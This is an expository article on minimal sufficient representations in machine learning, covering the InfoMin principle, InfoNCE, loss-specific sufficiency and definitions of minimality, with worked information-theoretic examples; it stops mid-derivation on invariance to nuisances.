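# The InfoMin Principle and Minimal Sufficient Representations

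## Information, conditional independence and learned representations

In machine learning, a representation is a description of an input that a model computes and uses in place of the original. An image classifier may turn a photograph of a million pixels into a list of two thousand numbers and name the object from the list alone. This step usually discards information, and the theory of minimal sufficient representations concerns which information it should discard. A representation is sufficient for a task if it retains everything in the input that is relevant to the task. A sufficient representation is minimal if it retains as little else as possible. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to contrastive learning, a way of training without labels in which a model learns to match two versions, or views, of the same data point.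 Its InfoMin principle states that the two views should share the information that the task needs and nothing more.

Which parts of an input a representation should keep depends on its purpose. Tian and colleagues recall Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character with a perfect memory, who cannot see why the dog he saw from the side at 3:14 should have the same name as the dog he saw from the front a minute later. A dog classifier has much the same difficulty with a representation that keeps every detail of every image. But a model that estimates the time of day needs some of the details that the dog classifier should ignore. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) make a similar point about speech in *The information bottleneck method*. A transcript preserves the words with orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, but identifying the speaker requires other parts of the signal. Tishby and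 colleagues therefore define relevance using a second variable, Y. Information in the input X is relevant to the extent that it is information about Y. In classification, Y is the label.

### The basic quantities, on a small example

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives a classification task small enough to work out by hand. The input has two parts, X = (A, U). A is a whole number drawn uniformly from 0 to 7, and U is a string of 16 fair random bits independent of A and the label. The clean label is 1 if A is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Noise flips the clean label with probability 0.2 when A is even and 0.1 when A is odd, giving the label Y.

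| Value of A | Clean label | Probability of a flip | Probability that Y = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 or 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 or 7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last column determines the posterior η(X), the vector of label probabilities given the input. The posterior takes four values, each with probability one quarter. The best classifier predicts 1 exactly when A is at least 4, and it still errs 15% of the time because the input does not fully determine the label.

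Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable with probabilities p(x) it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that someone needs, on average, to pin down the value. Eight equally likely values of A take 3 bits and U takes 16. Because the two are independent their entropies add, and H(X) = 19 bits. The label is 1 half of the time, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. A binary variable that takes one of its values with probability p has entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.722 bits at a flip rate of 0.2 and 0.469 bits at 0.1. The two rates are equally common, so H(Y|X) is the average of the two entropies, 0.595 bits. This remaining uncertainty is label noise, which no model can remove by extracting more information from the input.

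Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.595 = 0.405 bits.

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. For example, a 19-bit input can contain 0.405 bits of information about its label. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the variables are independent. It also equals the average, over pairs that occur together, of the logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y), a form that matters for contrastive learning. The ratio compares how probable y is given x with how probable it is in general.

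Conditional mutual information repeats the comparison for someone who already has a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

It is the further reduction in uncertainty about Y that X brings on top of Z. When it is zero, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, which is written X ⊥ Y | Z: anyone who has Z gains nothing about Y from X. In the example Y ⊥ U | A, since the random bits are useless to someone who has A. The chain rule ties the conditional and unconditional quantities together. The information that X and Z jointly hold about Y is what Z holds alone plus what X adds to it:

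I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z).

Conditioning can either lower or raise mutual information. For example, the label is 1 with probability 1/2 whether A is odd or even, so the parity of A alone has zero information about the label. But once we know whether A is at least 4, parity indicates how noisy the label is. Adding parity reduces the remaining uncertainty about the label from h(0.15) = 0.6098 bits, where 0.15 is the average flip rate, to 0.5955 bits. The conditional mutual information is therefore about 0.014 bits. This is small, but checking features one at a time would miss it, so exact tests of relevance have to be conditional.

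### What processing can and cannot do

A representation Z is a variable that a model computes from the input X, possibly with added noise that is independent of the label Y. This makes Y – X – Z a Markov chain, which means that Y ⊥ Z | X. All of Z's information about Y comes from X, so someone who knows X learns nothing more about Y from Z.

An upper limit on every representation follows in two lines. The chain rule can split the information that X and Z jointly hold about Y in either order:

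I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z).

The Markov chain makes the second term on the left zero, which leaves

I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data processing inequality, which means that no computation on the input can create information about the label. The derivation also shows that the information about the label lost in a representation Z is exactly I(X;Y|Z), the information the input X still provides about the label Y once Z is known.

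The amount of information a representation retains about the input is a poor guide to its value. In Nikolaou's example, no representation can have more than 0.405 bits of information about Y. Z = A reaches that limit with 3 bits of information about the input, while Z = U retains 16 bits about the input and none about Y.

Shwartz-Ziv (2021) notes in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that exact calculation of these quantities is feasible only for a limited set of problems with well-defined probability distributions. For images or speech, researchers have to rely on estimates and bounds. Mutual information also does not change under any invertible transformation, so an encrypted photograph has exactly as much information about its subject as the original, for anyone with unlimited means of decoding it. A deep network cannot add information about the label to its input, but it can put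 the information into a form that a simple model can use. Mutual information does not measure that improvement.

### Encoders, views and contrastive learning

The encoder is the part of a model that computes Z from X. A prediction head is a smaller model, often a linear classifier, that predicts Y from Z. This split is useful when labels are scarce. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which engineers first train the encoder on unlabelled data and then use the available labels either to adjust the encoder or to train a light head on top of it. When they freeze the encoder and train only a linear head, the head's accuracy serves as a measure of the representation's quality.

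Contrastive learning is one method for the first of these stages. It uses pairs of views, v1 and v2, of the same data point, such as two random crops of a photograph, a photograph's brightness and its colour, two moments of a video, or a picture and its accompanying sound. These are called positive pairs, and views of different data points form negative pairs. Training adjusts the encoder to separate the positive pairs from the negative ones.

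The usual training objective is the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. The model receives v1 and N candidates for its partner, of which one is the true v2 and the other N − 1 come from elsewhere in the data. It gives each candidate a score s, typically a measure of similarity between the two encoded views, and the loss is

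L = −E log ( exp s(v1, true partner) / Σ exp s(v1, candidate) ),

where the sum runs over all N candidates and E stands for the average over the data. This is the ordinary loss for a classification problem with N classes in which the right answer is the true partner.

The connection with mutual information comes from asking what the best possible scores would be. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given candidate is the true partner is proportional to p(v2|v1)/p(v2), the density ratio for that candidate. An ideal model therefore has exp s proportional to this ratio, and the average logarithm of the ratio over positive pairs is precisely I(v1;v2). van den Oord and colleagues derive the bound

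I(v1;v2) ≥ log N − L,

which becomes tighter as N grows. A model that guesses at random has a loss of log N, so the bound is zero. A model that always finds the partner with certainty has a loss of zero, and the bound is log N. It follows that a run with 1,024 candidates can certify at most 10 bits of shared information, however much the views really have in common. Estimates of mutual information from InfoNCE are lower bounds with a ceiling, and they depend on the encoder as well as on the data.

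The encoder lowers the loss by capturing what the two views share, because only features of v1 that carry information about v2 help to find the partner. Dropping features that occur in only one view does not raise the loss. The choice of views therefore strongly influences what the representation contains, even though training uses no labels.

Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on 100 hours of speech from 251 speakers, using the past of a recording as one view and short segments of its near future as the other. A linear classifier on the resulting representation identified the speaker with 97.4% accuracy, against 98.5% for a network that they trained from the start on speaker labels. For the 41 phones, the individual sounds of speech, the accuracy was 64.6%, against 74.6% for the network with labels. The representation retained both the voice and much of the speech content, which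 the past and near future of a recording share. Speaker identity is excess information for a system that only has to recognise phones, and phone content is excess for one that only has to identify speakers. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised phone accuracy from 64.6% to 72.5% without changing the representation, which shows that a representation can contain information that a linear classifier cannot use.

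### Where the idea comes from, and a second meaning of "infomin"

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the purpose of statistics as reducing data by excluding the irrelevant information in a sample and isolating "the whole of the relevant information". He called a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds anything about the unknown parameter. For the bias of a coin, the number of heads in a hundred tosses is sufficient, because their order adds nothing. The full record of the tosses is also sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not require any reduction. Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, defined a minimal sufficient statistic as one that is a function of every other sufficient statistic, and so reduces the data as far as possible while remaining sufficient.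 Tishby and colleagues replaced the unknown parameter with an observed variable Y and made sufficiency a matter of degree, with a weight β that sets the trade-off between keeping information about Y and discarding information about the input X. As Shwartz-Ziv explains, this relaxes the classical notion in two respects, since the mapping from X to the representation Z may be random and may retain only part of the relevant information. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) reviews how these ideas apply to learning without labels. Tian and colleagues focused on choosing the data that the encoder sees rather than the encoder itself. Under their proposition, the best views for a known task share as little information as possible while each retains all the information about the label. They offered InfoMin as a complement to the older InfoMax principle, under which a representation should capture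 as much about the input as it can, and held that more information helps only to the extent that the task can use it.

*Scalable Infomin Learning* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses "infomin" for a different problem: learning a representation Z that predicts Y well but contains no information about a chosen attribute T, such as race, gender or age. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a weighted penalty on I(Z;T). The usual method trains a second network, the adversary, to recover T from Z, and trains the encoder to prevent this. However, a poorly trained adversary may miss information about T that remains in Z. Chen and colleagues replace the adversary with correlations between transformed one-dimensional projections of Z and T, which a standard matrix calculation can compute directly.

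The two problems coincide in the special case where T is the whole input X, because the penalty then applies to all information about the input and the objective becomes that of the information bottleneck. For a narrower T, they can conflict. Suppose age helps to predict the label and nothing else in the input provides the same information. A sufficient representation must then retain what age contributes, while the penalty of Chen and colleagues pushes the encoder to remove it. Removing it lowers accuracy, which a designer may accept for the sake of fairness.

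## How sufficiency is defined

A representation Z is sufficient for the label Y if someone who knows Z can learn nothing more about Y from the input X. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, write this as I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Other works state the definition differently, but the following conditions are all equivalent:

1. Y ⊥ X | Z: once Z is known, the input adds nothing about the label.
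2. I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y): the representation has as much information about the label as the input has.
3. η(X) is a function of Z: the representation alone determines the exact label probabilities.

Conditions 1 and 2 agree because, as the derivation of the data processing inequality showed, I(Z;Y) falls short of I(X;Y) by exactly I(X;Y|Z).

Condition 3 takes one more step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability vectors, D(p‖q) = Σ p_k log₂(p_k/q_k), is never negative and is zero only if p and q are the same. Let η_Z be the vector of label probabilities given Z alone. Someone who knows both X and Z has the label probabilities η(X), since Z adds nothing to X. The information that Z loses is then the average divergence between the two vectors, a formula that Shwartz-Ziv also gives:

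I(X;Y|Z) = E D(η(X) ‖ η_Z).

If the loss is zero, then for practically every input η(X) equals η_Z, which depends only on Z. Conversely, if η(X) is a function of Z, the label probabilities given both X and Z depend only on Z, which is condition 1.

In the running example, suppose Z records only whether A is at least 4. For the upper half of the values, the true probability that Y = 1 is 0.8 or 0.9, but the probability given Z is their average, 0.85. The divergences are 0.0130 and 0.0157 bits, and the lower half gives the same two numbers by symmetry. Their average is 0.014 bits, which equals the information that parity added in the earlier calculation. Z is therefore not quite sufficient, but adding parity makes it so.

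### The raw input is always sufficient

Setting Z = X trivially satisfies all of the conditions. Shwartz-Ziv describes such a representation as copying information and extracting nothing. Any invertible transformation of the input also satisfies the conditions. A sufficient representation stays sufficient when more information is added. In the running example, A is sufficient, and so is A together with any number of the random bits in U.

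Sufficiency sets a lower limit on the information a representation keeps, but no upper limit. A network that passes a photograph through unchanged satisfies the definition, and so does one that keeps only the few features the label depends on. Only minimality requires the network to discard the other information.

### Sufficient statistics and sufficient dimension reduction

Fisher's definition of sufficiency has the same form. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, defines a sufficient reduction of X by condition 1 or by either of two equivalent statements, one of which is that the distribution of X given the reduction does not depend on Y. Replacing X with a whole data set and Y with an unknown parameter gives Fisher's definition.

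A classical sufficient statistic, such as the number of heads in a hundred coin tosses, summarises a sample and has to be sufficient whatever the coin's bias. A learned representation summarises a single input, such as one photograph, under one fixed joint distribution of inputs and labels. Classical sufficiency also requires a model of the data. The number of heads is sufficient if the tosses are independent, but the order matters if each toss influences the next. Cook recalls that some readers took George Box's remark that all models are wrong to mean that only the full data are ever sufficient. Representation learning has a similar difficulty, because nobody knows the exact joint distribution of photographs and labels.

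Sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of regression statistics, is closer to representation learning because it also reduces the input while preserving its relation to Y. The reduction is usually linear. For an input vector X, the aim is to find a matrix B with few columns such that Y ⊥ X | BᵀX. *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Boonstra, Kim and Young, 2025) describes the usual target, the central subspace, as the intersection of all subspaces that preserve the conditional distribution of Y and, under mild conditions, the smallest such subspace.

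A sufficient representation can need more dimensions if it must be linear. *Transformed sufficient dimension reduction* (2014) gives an example in which Y depends on the input only through X₁ + X₂² + X₃³ + exp(X₄). That single number is a sufficient representation, but a linear reduction needs all four coordinates.

Representations with the same number of dimensions can also carry different amounts of information. When the measurements in two classes follow normal distributions with different means and the same covariance matrix, one weighted sum of the measurements, Fisher's linear discriminant, is sufficient, because the log odds between the classes equal that sum plus a constant. Boonstra and colleagues show that in this case the central subspace is the same as the central discriminant subspace, the smallest subspace that preserves the best classification. Both have only one dimension,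 the direction given by the sum's weights. However, classification requires only knowing which side of a threshold the sum falls on, which is at most one bit, while a probability forecast requires the sum's value.

Statisticians in this field have long used different subspaces for different purposes. Besides the central discriminant subspace, they use the central mean subspace, which preserves only the mean of Y given X and is enough for someone who will use only that mean. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) gives an example in which X affects both the mean and the covariance of the response, so the central mean subspace differs from the central subspace.

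### Sufficiency for a particular loss

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) extends this point to representations of any form. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, given the actual label. For each input, the Bayes-optimal prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss under η(X). Sevetlidis calls a representation Bayes-sufficient, for a given distribution and loss, if some prediction head can use it to make a Bayes-optimal prediction for practically every input. The definition allows any head, including one far more complex than a linear classifier.

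In the first example, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.55 for one input and 0.95 for the other. A classifier that minimises its error rate predicts 1 for both, so a representation can merge them without changing the predictions. But merging them makes probability forecasts worse. If the inputs are equally common, the best single forecast for the merged pair is 0.75, and the average log loss rises from 0.640 to 0.811 bits, while the error rate stays at 25%.

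When the best prediction is unique, a representation Z is Bayes-sufficient exactly when that prediction is a function of Z. If Z is Bayes-sufficient, an optimal head outputs the best prediction from Z, so the prediction is a function of Z. Conversely, if the prediction is a function of Z, that function can serve as the head. To find what a representation must retain for a given loss, it is therefore enough to find the best prediction under that loss, which Sevetlidis derives for the standard cases.

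| Loss | Cost of a prediction | What Z must determine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-one loss | 1 for a wrong class, 0 for the right one | The most probable class (the Bayes class) |
| Squared loss | Squared distance from the outcome | The mean of Y given X |
| Brier loss, two classes | Squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome, 0 or 1 | The probability that Y = 1 given X |
| Log loss | Minus the logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual class | All the class probabilities, η(X) |
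| Any strictly proper scoring rule | A score whose expected value is lowest only for the true distribution | The whole distribution of Y given X |

Under zero-one loss, the expected loss of predicting class k is 1 − η_k(X), which is lowest for the most probable class. Under squared loss, the expected loss of predicting a is the variance of Y given X plus the squared distance from a to the conditional mean. Under log loss, the expected loss of a forecast q is the entropy of η(X) plus D(η(X)‖q), which is minimized only when q = η(X). Other losses have other targets, such as the conditional median for absolute error.

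For a label coded as 0 or 1, the conditional mean is the probability that Y = 1, so squared loss, Brier loss and log loss all require the same information. Zero-one loss requires only knowing which side of 1/2 that probability falls on.

An input can have more than one optimal prediction. Suppose predictions a and b are both optimal for one input, only a is optimal for a second, and only b is optimal for a third. A representation can merge the first input with either of the others, since a head can output the prediction that is optimal for both, but no prediction is optimal for all three. Sevetlidis therefore requires one prediction that is optimal for all the inputs that a representation merges.

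The log-loss row of the table is the same as condition 3, so the mutual-information definition of sufficiency is Bayes-sufficiency for log loss. Knowing η(X) is enough to work out the best prediction under any loss on Y, as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes. A representation that is sufficient for log loss is therefore sufficient for every other loss on Y. But a representation can be sufficient for another loss and not for log loss, as the inputs at 0.55 and 0.95 show.

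### An exact calculation

Sevetlidis measures the difference on a distribution small enough to sum over completely. The input contains a class indicator C, equal to +1 or −1, and a confidence level K from 1 to 5, both uniform and independent of each other. When C = +1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 as K goes from 1 to 5. When C = −1, it is 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05. The input also contains W, which takes seven values and has no bearing on the label. The log losses below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

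| Representation | Distinct values | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) | Sufficient for classification | Sufficient for log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 2 | 75% | 0.5623 | Yes | No |
| (C, K) | 10 | 75% | 0.5038 | Yes | Yes |
| (C, K, W) | 70 | 75% | 0.5038 | Yes | Yes |

All three representations determine the Bayes class, so their best classifiers are equally accurate. C alone has a higher log loss because it merges five different probabilities into their average, 0.75 or 0.25. The gap of 0.0585 nats, or 0.084 bits, equals the information about the label Y that C loses. The full input has 0.273 bits of information about Y, so C discards about 31% of it without losing accuracy. An accuracy test therefore cannot establish sufficiency in the sense of mutual information, even with unlimited data and a perfect head.

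The irrelevant coordinate W changes neither measure when the head uses the exact population probabilities. Heads that Sevetlidis fitted to 10,000 examples had log losses of 0.5624, 0.5043 and 0.5073, so W raised the loss slightly when the head had 70 probabilities to estimate from the data instead of 10. He also trained neural encoders on data from this distribution and on iNaturalist wildlife photographs to see which distinctions they retain.

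In the running example, Nikolaou finds that one bit about the input, whether A is at least 4, is enough for classification, but minimizing log loss also requires a second bit, the parity of A. Even a perfect probability forecast doesn't need the other 17 of the input's 19 bits.

Two classification tasks on the same data can also require different information. Suppose wrongly predicting 1 incurs six times the loss of wrongly predicting 0. The best rule is then to predict 1 only when its probability exceeds 6/7, or about 0.857. That holds when A is 5 or 7 (probability 0.9) but not when A is 4 or 6 (probability 0.8). A single bit recording whether A is at least 4 was enough for ordinary accuracy, but it cannot separate these cases. A head using only that bit can do no better than always predict 0, which requires no information about A and gives an average loss of 0.5, against 0.425 for the optimal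 rule.

### What "task-relevant" can mean

Papers on representation learning often say that a good representation keeps the task-relevant features and discards the rest. Sevetlidis objects that this has no definite meaning until both the distribution and the loss are fixed. The last example shows the role of the loss. To see the role of the distribution, suppose the labels in the running example flipped at a rate of 0.15 for every value of A. Parity would then have no effect on the posterior, so a forecaster could discard it. Only the noise would have changed, not the inputs or the rule for the clean label.

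Condition 1 gives "relevant" an exact meaning without mentioning a loss, by requiring whatever could be needed for any loss on Y. This is a sensible default when nobody knows how the predictions will be used. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) describes a retailer who forecasts demand Y and then chooses how much stock to buy at a wholesale price c and sell at a price of 1. The best quantity is the level that demand exceeds with probability c. The retailer needs only that one quantile of demand in each store if c is fixed, but if c changes from day to day, the forecast has to cover many quantiles, and in the limit the whole distribution.

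Gopalan and colleagues define an intermediate kind of sufficiency, in which a set of statistics determines a nearly optimal action under each loss in a family. For the losses (Y − a)^m, with m even and at most M, the first M moments of Y are enough. For an outcome between 0 and 1 and all losses that are convex and do not change too steeply, about ε^(−2/3) statistics suffice to come within ε of the optimum, compared with about 1/ε without convexity. A designer who knows roughly how people will use a prediction can therefore aim for less than the full posterior without committing to a single loss.

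The objection has less force against claims of irrelevance. In the running example, Y ⊥ U | A, so keeping the random bits in addition to A cannot reduce the expected loss under any loss on Y. This conclusion still depends on the distribution. The choice of loss matters for features such as parity, which change the label probabilities but do not always change the best prediction. Whether such a feature is relevant depends on how people will use the prediction. Tian and colleagues count these features as relevant because they define the information that a task needs through mutual information with the label, although they evaluate representations largely by classification accuracy in their experiments.

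## How minimality is defined and tested

In the running example, the full 19-bit input, the number A and the posterior η(X) are all sufficient for the label. They differ in what else they retain. There are three common ways to define exactly which sufficient representations are minimal:

1. Functional definition: Z is sufficient, and it is a function of every other sufficient representation.
2. Information definition: Z is sufficient, and no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;Z).
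3. Independence test: Z is sufficient, and Z ⊥ X | Y, so someone who knows the label learns nothing more about the input from Z.

The functional definition is Lehmann and Scheffé's, with representations in place of statistics. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) derive the independence test from the information definition, assuming that the labels are a function of the input. When labels are noisy, usually no representation can pass the independence test.

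### The posterior is minimal

The posterior η(X) meets the functional definition. A representation is sufficient exactly when η(X) is a function of it, so η(X) is sufficient and is a function of every other sufficient representation. Any other representation that meets the definition is a relabelling of η(X), because each is a function of the other. In the running example, the posterior merges the values of A into four pairs and drops the random bits in U.

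The posterior also meets the information definition. If η(X) is a function of Z, then by the data processing inequality

I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;η(X)) = H(η(X)),

where the equality holds because the input determines η(X). No sufficient representation can have less than H(η(X)) bits of information about the input, and η(X) has exactly that amount.

Dubois and colleagues prove that the functional and information definitions select the same representations when the encoder is deterministic, but the definitions can differ when the encoder adds noise. For example, if Z consists of η(X) and a fresh coin toss, the toss adds no information about the input, so I(X;Z) is still H(η(X)) and Z is minimal by the information definition. But the toss can't be computed from η(X), so Z is not a function of every sufficient representation. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the functional definition is not really meaningful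 for randomised representations. The example also shows that a minimal representation can have any number of extra coordinates, provided that they add no information about the input.

### A floor for every loss

Nikolaou proves a version of this lower limit for any loss with a unique Bayes-optimal prediction a*(X). If Z is sufficient for that loss, then

I(X;Z) ≥ H(a*(X)).

The proof is the same as for the posterior, because a representation sufficient for a loss determines the best prediction under that loss. Equality holds exactly when Z ⊥ X | a*(X), which means Z depends on the input only through the best prediction. Sufficiency for that loss does not require distinguishing between inputs that have the same best prediction.

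The floor in the running example depends on the loss:

| Loss | What the best prediction depends on | Floor on I(X;Z) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-one loss | Whether A is at least 4 | 1 bit |
| Wrongly predicting 1 costs six times as much as wrongly predicting 0 | Whether A is 5 or 7 | 0.811 bits |
| Log loss | Whether A is at least 4, and its parity | 2 bits |

The unequal costs give the lowest floor because the best rule predicts 1 for only a quarter of the inputs, and h(0.25) = 0.811.

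For continuous inputs, the minimum of I(X;Z) over sufficient representations can be infinite. When two classes follow normal distributions with different means and the same covariance matrix, the posterior varies continuously, so H(η(X)) is infinite, and so is I(X;Z) for every sufficient representation. The information definition then cannot distinguish the posterior from the raw input, although the functional definition still can. Nikolaou avoids this problem by assuming discrete inputs with finite entropy. Dimension can also be a problem. Achille and Soatto (2017) note in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* that finite-dimensional representations that are both minimal and sufficient do not exist in general. With K classes, the posterior can be written as K − 1 numbers, but for a continuous target it is a density, which a network can only approximate.

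### What the independence test measures

The chain rule can split the information that X and Y jointly hold about Z in either order:

I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The second term on the left is zero, because Z comes from the input and from noise that is independent of the label. This leaves

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

A representation's information about the input, I(X;Z), is its information about the label, I(Z;Y), plus a remainder, I(X;Z|Y), that the label does not account for. Every sufficient representation has I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), so minimising I(X;Z) among sufficient representations is the same as minimising the remainder. The stricter independence test requires the remainder to be zero.

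If the label is a function of the input, the remainder I(X;Z|Y) can be zero, because the encoder can compute the label and output it. With Z = Y, the remainder is I(X;Y|Y) = 0. A sufficient representation is therefore minimal exactly when Z ⊥ X | Y, as Dubois and colleagues argue. In a noiseless version of the running example, Y = 1 exactly when A is at least 4. The label is then a minimal representation with 1 bit of information about the input. Z = A is also sufficient, but it has 3 bits, and its remainder is 2 bits because each label leaves four possible values of A.

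A constant representation satisfies Z ⊥ X | Y, so the condition must be paired with sufficiency. Some authors still use "minimal" for the independence condition alone. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) defines a representation as minimal for a factor, such as an object's shape, if that factor fully determines the representation. It treats sufficiency as a separate property, so a constant counts as minimal even though it carries no information.

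### Why the test fails when labels are noisy

With its noisy labels restored, the running example gives the following values in bits:

| Representation | Information about X | Information about Y | Remainder given Y | Sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U | 16 | 0 | 16 | No |
| Whether A is at least 4 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.610 | No |
| η(X) | 2 | 0.405 | 1.595 | Yes |
| η(X) and a fresh coin toss | 2 | 0.405 | 1.595 | Yes |
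| A | 3 | 0.405 | 2.595 | Yes |
| X | 19 | 0.405 | 18.595 | Yes |

The posterior is minimal, but it fails the independence test by 1.595 bits. For example, an input with A = 5 and an input with A = 1 can both have the label 1 if noise flipped the second input's label. Their posterior probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so a sufficient representation has to distinguish them. Z therefore still carries information about the input when the label is known. Among inputs with the label 1, the posterior values 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 occur with frequencies 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.45. The entropy of this distribution is 1.595 bits, and by symmetry it is the same for the label 0.

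In general, η(X) is a function of any sufficient Z, so

I(X;Z|Y) ≥ H(η(X)|Y).

A sufficient representation can therefore pass the independence test only if any two inputs that can receive the same label have the same posterior.

With two classes, any label noise prevents the label from determining the posterior, unless the input carries no information about the label. Nikolaou proves this as follows. If the input is informative, the posterior probability of label 1 takes at least two values. If there is also noise, at least one of these values lies strictly between 0 and 1, and both labels occur there. At least one label also occurs at another value, so that label does not determine the posterior.

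There are exceptions with more classes. Suppose photographs show cats, dogs, cars and trucks equally often, but are so blurred that a viewer can tell only whether the subject is an animal or a vehicle. The labels are noisy, since one bit of uncertainty remains after seeing the photograph. But the posterior takes only two values, and the label determines which. The representation "animal or vehicle" has 1 bit of information about both the input and the label, so it is sufficient and passes the test. The test therefore fails because inputs with different posteriors can share a label, which noise causes in most realistic problems.

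Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, measure minimality by H(Z|Y), the uncertainty about the representation that remains given the task variable. Their encoders are deterministic, so H(Z|Y) equals the remainder I(X;Z|Y), and minimising it among sufficient representations finds the minimal one. With a randomised encoder, H(Z|Y) would also count the encoder's own noise; the coin toss in the table would add one bit. One of their theorems sets the remainder to zero for the minimal representation learned from labels. This is correct for noiseless labels, but in the running example the remainder is 1.595 bits.

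### Fischer's minimum necessary information

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposes a criterion that he calls the minimum necessary information. It asks for

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

The second equality is sufficiency, which Fischer calls necessity. Given the first equality, the identity above makes the remainder zero. The criterion is therefore another form of the independence test and is unattainable in the same cases. In the running example, it requires a sufficient representation with 0.405 bits of information about the input, but sufficiency needs 2 bits.

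Nikolaou used the same three-way equality in two earlier papers on boosting, where he called it lossless maximal compression, and his 2026 paper corrects them. He proves that a deterministic representation can satisfy the equality only if the Gács–Körner common information of X and Y equals I(X;Y). This common information is the largest entropy of any variable that one can compute exactly from X alone and also from Y alone. In the photograph example, the variable "animal or vehicle" qualifies, and the common information is 1 bit. In the running example, a noisy binary label doesn't determine any non-trivial property of the input with certainty. Only a constant qualifies, so the common information is zero, although the mutual information is 0.405 bits. With two classes and an informative input, the equality requires noiseless labels.

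Fischer acknowledges that his criterion may be unattainable. The ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) has a maximum for any given data distribution, and he writes that this maximum is 1 only when the label is a function of the input. That condition is right for two classes but slightly too strict in general, as the photograph example shows. He defends using the criterion anyway because common image datasets give each distinct image a single label, so a sufficiently powerful model can come very close. Dubois and colleagues defend their assumption of noiseless labels in the same way, but grant that it may not hold in the real world.

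That defence wrongly equates a dataset with the distribution behind it. If every input in a sample occurs once, the sample contains no visible label noise, however noisy the labelling process was. A classifier that reproduces every training label then satisfies the three-way equality on the sample, whether it has learned the task or memorised the noise. Nikolaou demonstrates this with five learners, each trained on 4,096 points from the running example until it fitted almost every noisy label. For all five, the information that their predictions had about the training labels, divided by the entropy of those labels, was 0.99 out of a possible 1. On new data, their error rates exceeded the optimal 15% by 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points. A test of minimality therefore has to use the population or fresh data.

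Fischer also reads the remainder I(X;Z|Y) as the distance, in bits, between a model and the ideal, and he builds a training objective on it. With noisy labels that reading needs a correction, because H(η(X)|Y) bits are unavoidable. For a sufficient representation, the true excess is

I(X;Z|Y) − H(η(X)|Y) = I(X;Z) − H(η(X)).

The representation Z = A has a remainder of 2.595 bits, of which 1.595 are necessary and 1 is excess. For discrete, deterministic outputs, the remainder equals H(Z|Y), which can be estimated from held-out labelled data. The correction term is usually unknown, but it is the same for every model of a task, so it does not affect comparisons between sufficient models.

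Comparisons with insufficient models are less reliable. A representation that records only whether A is at least 4 has a remainder of 0.610 bits, so the formula puts its excess at −0.985 bits. The value is negative because the representation lacks information that a sufficient one would have. Nikolaou shows that the formula gives only a lower bound on H(Z|η(X)), the information in a deterministic output beyond the posterior. In his experiments, where most of the trained outputs were not sufficient for log loss, the estimates ranked learners reasonably well (rank correlation 0.85) but were 0.35 bits too low on average.

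### From minimality to invariance

A nuisance N is a factor that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as the lighting in a photograph when it is unrelated to the subject. A designer may want a representation Z invariant to nuisances, meaning that I(Z;N) = 0. One approach is to list the nuisances and train against each. Achille and Soatto (2018) offer an alternative in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* by showing that invariance to nuisances is equivalent to minimality.

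The connection is a bound on I(Z;N) that takes three steps to derive. It assumes that the nuisance influences Z only through the input.

First, Z cannot have more information about the label and the nuisance together than it has about the input:

I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).

Second, because N and Y are independent, knowing N cannot reduce what Z adds about the label:

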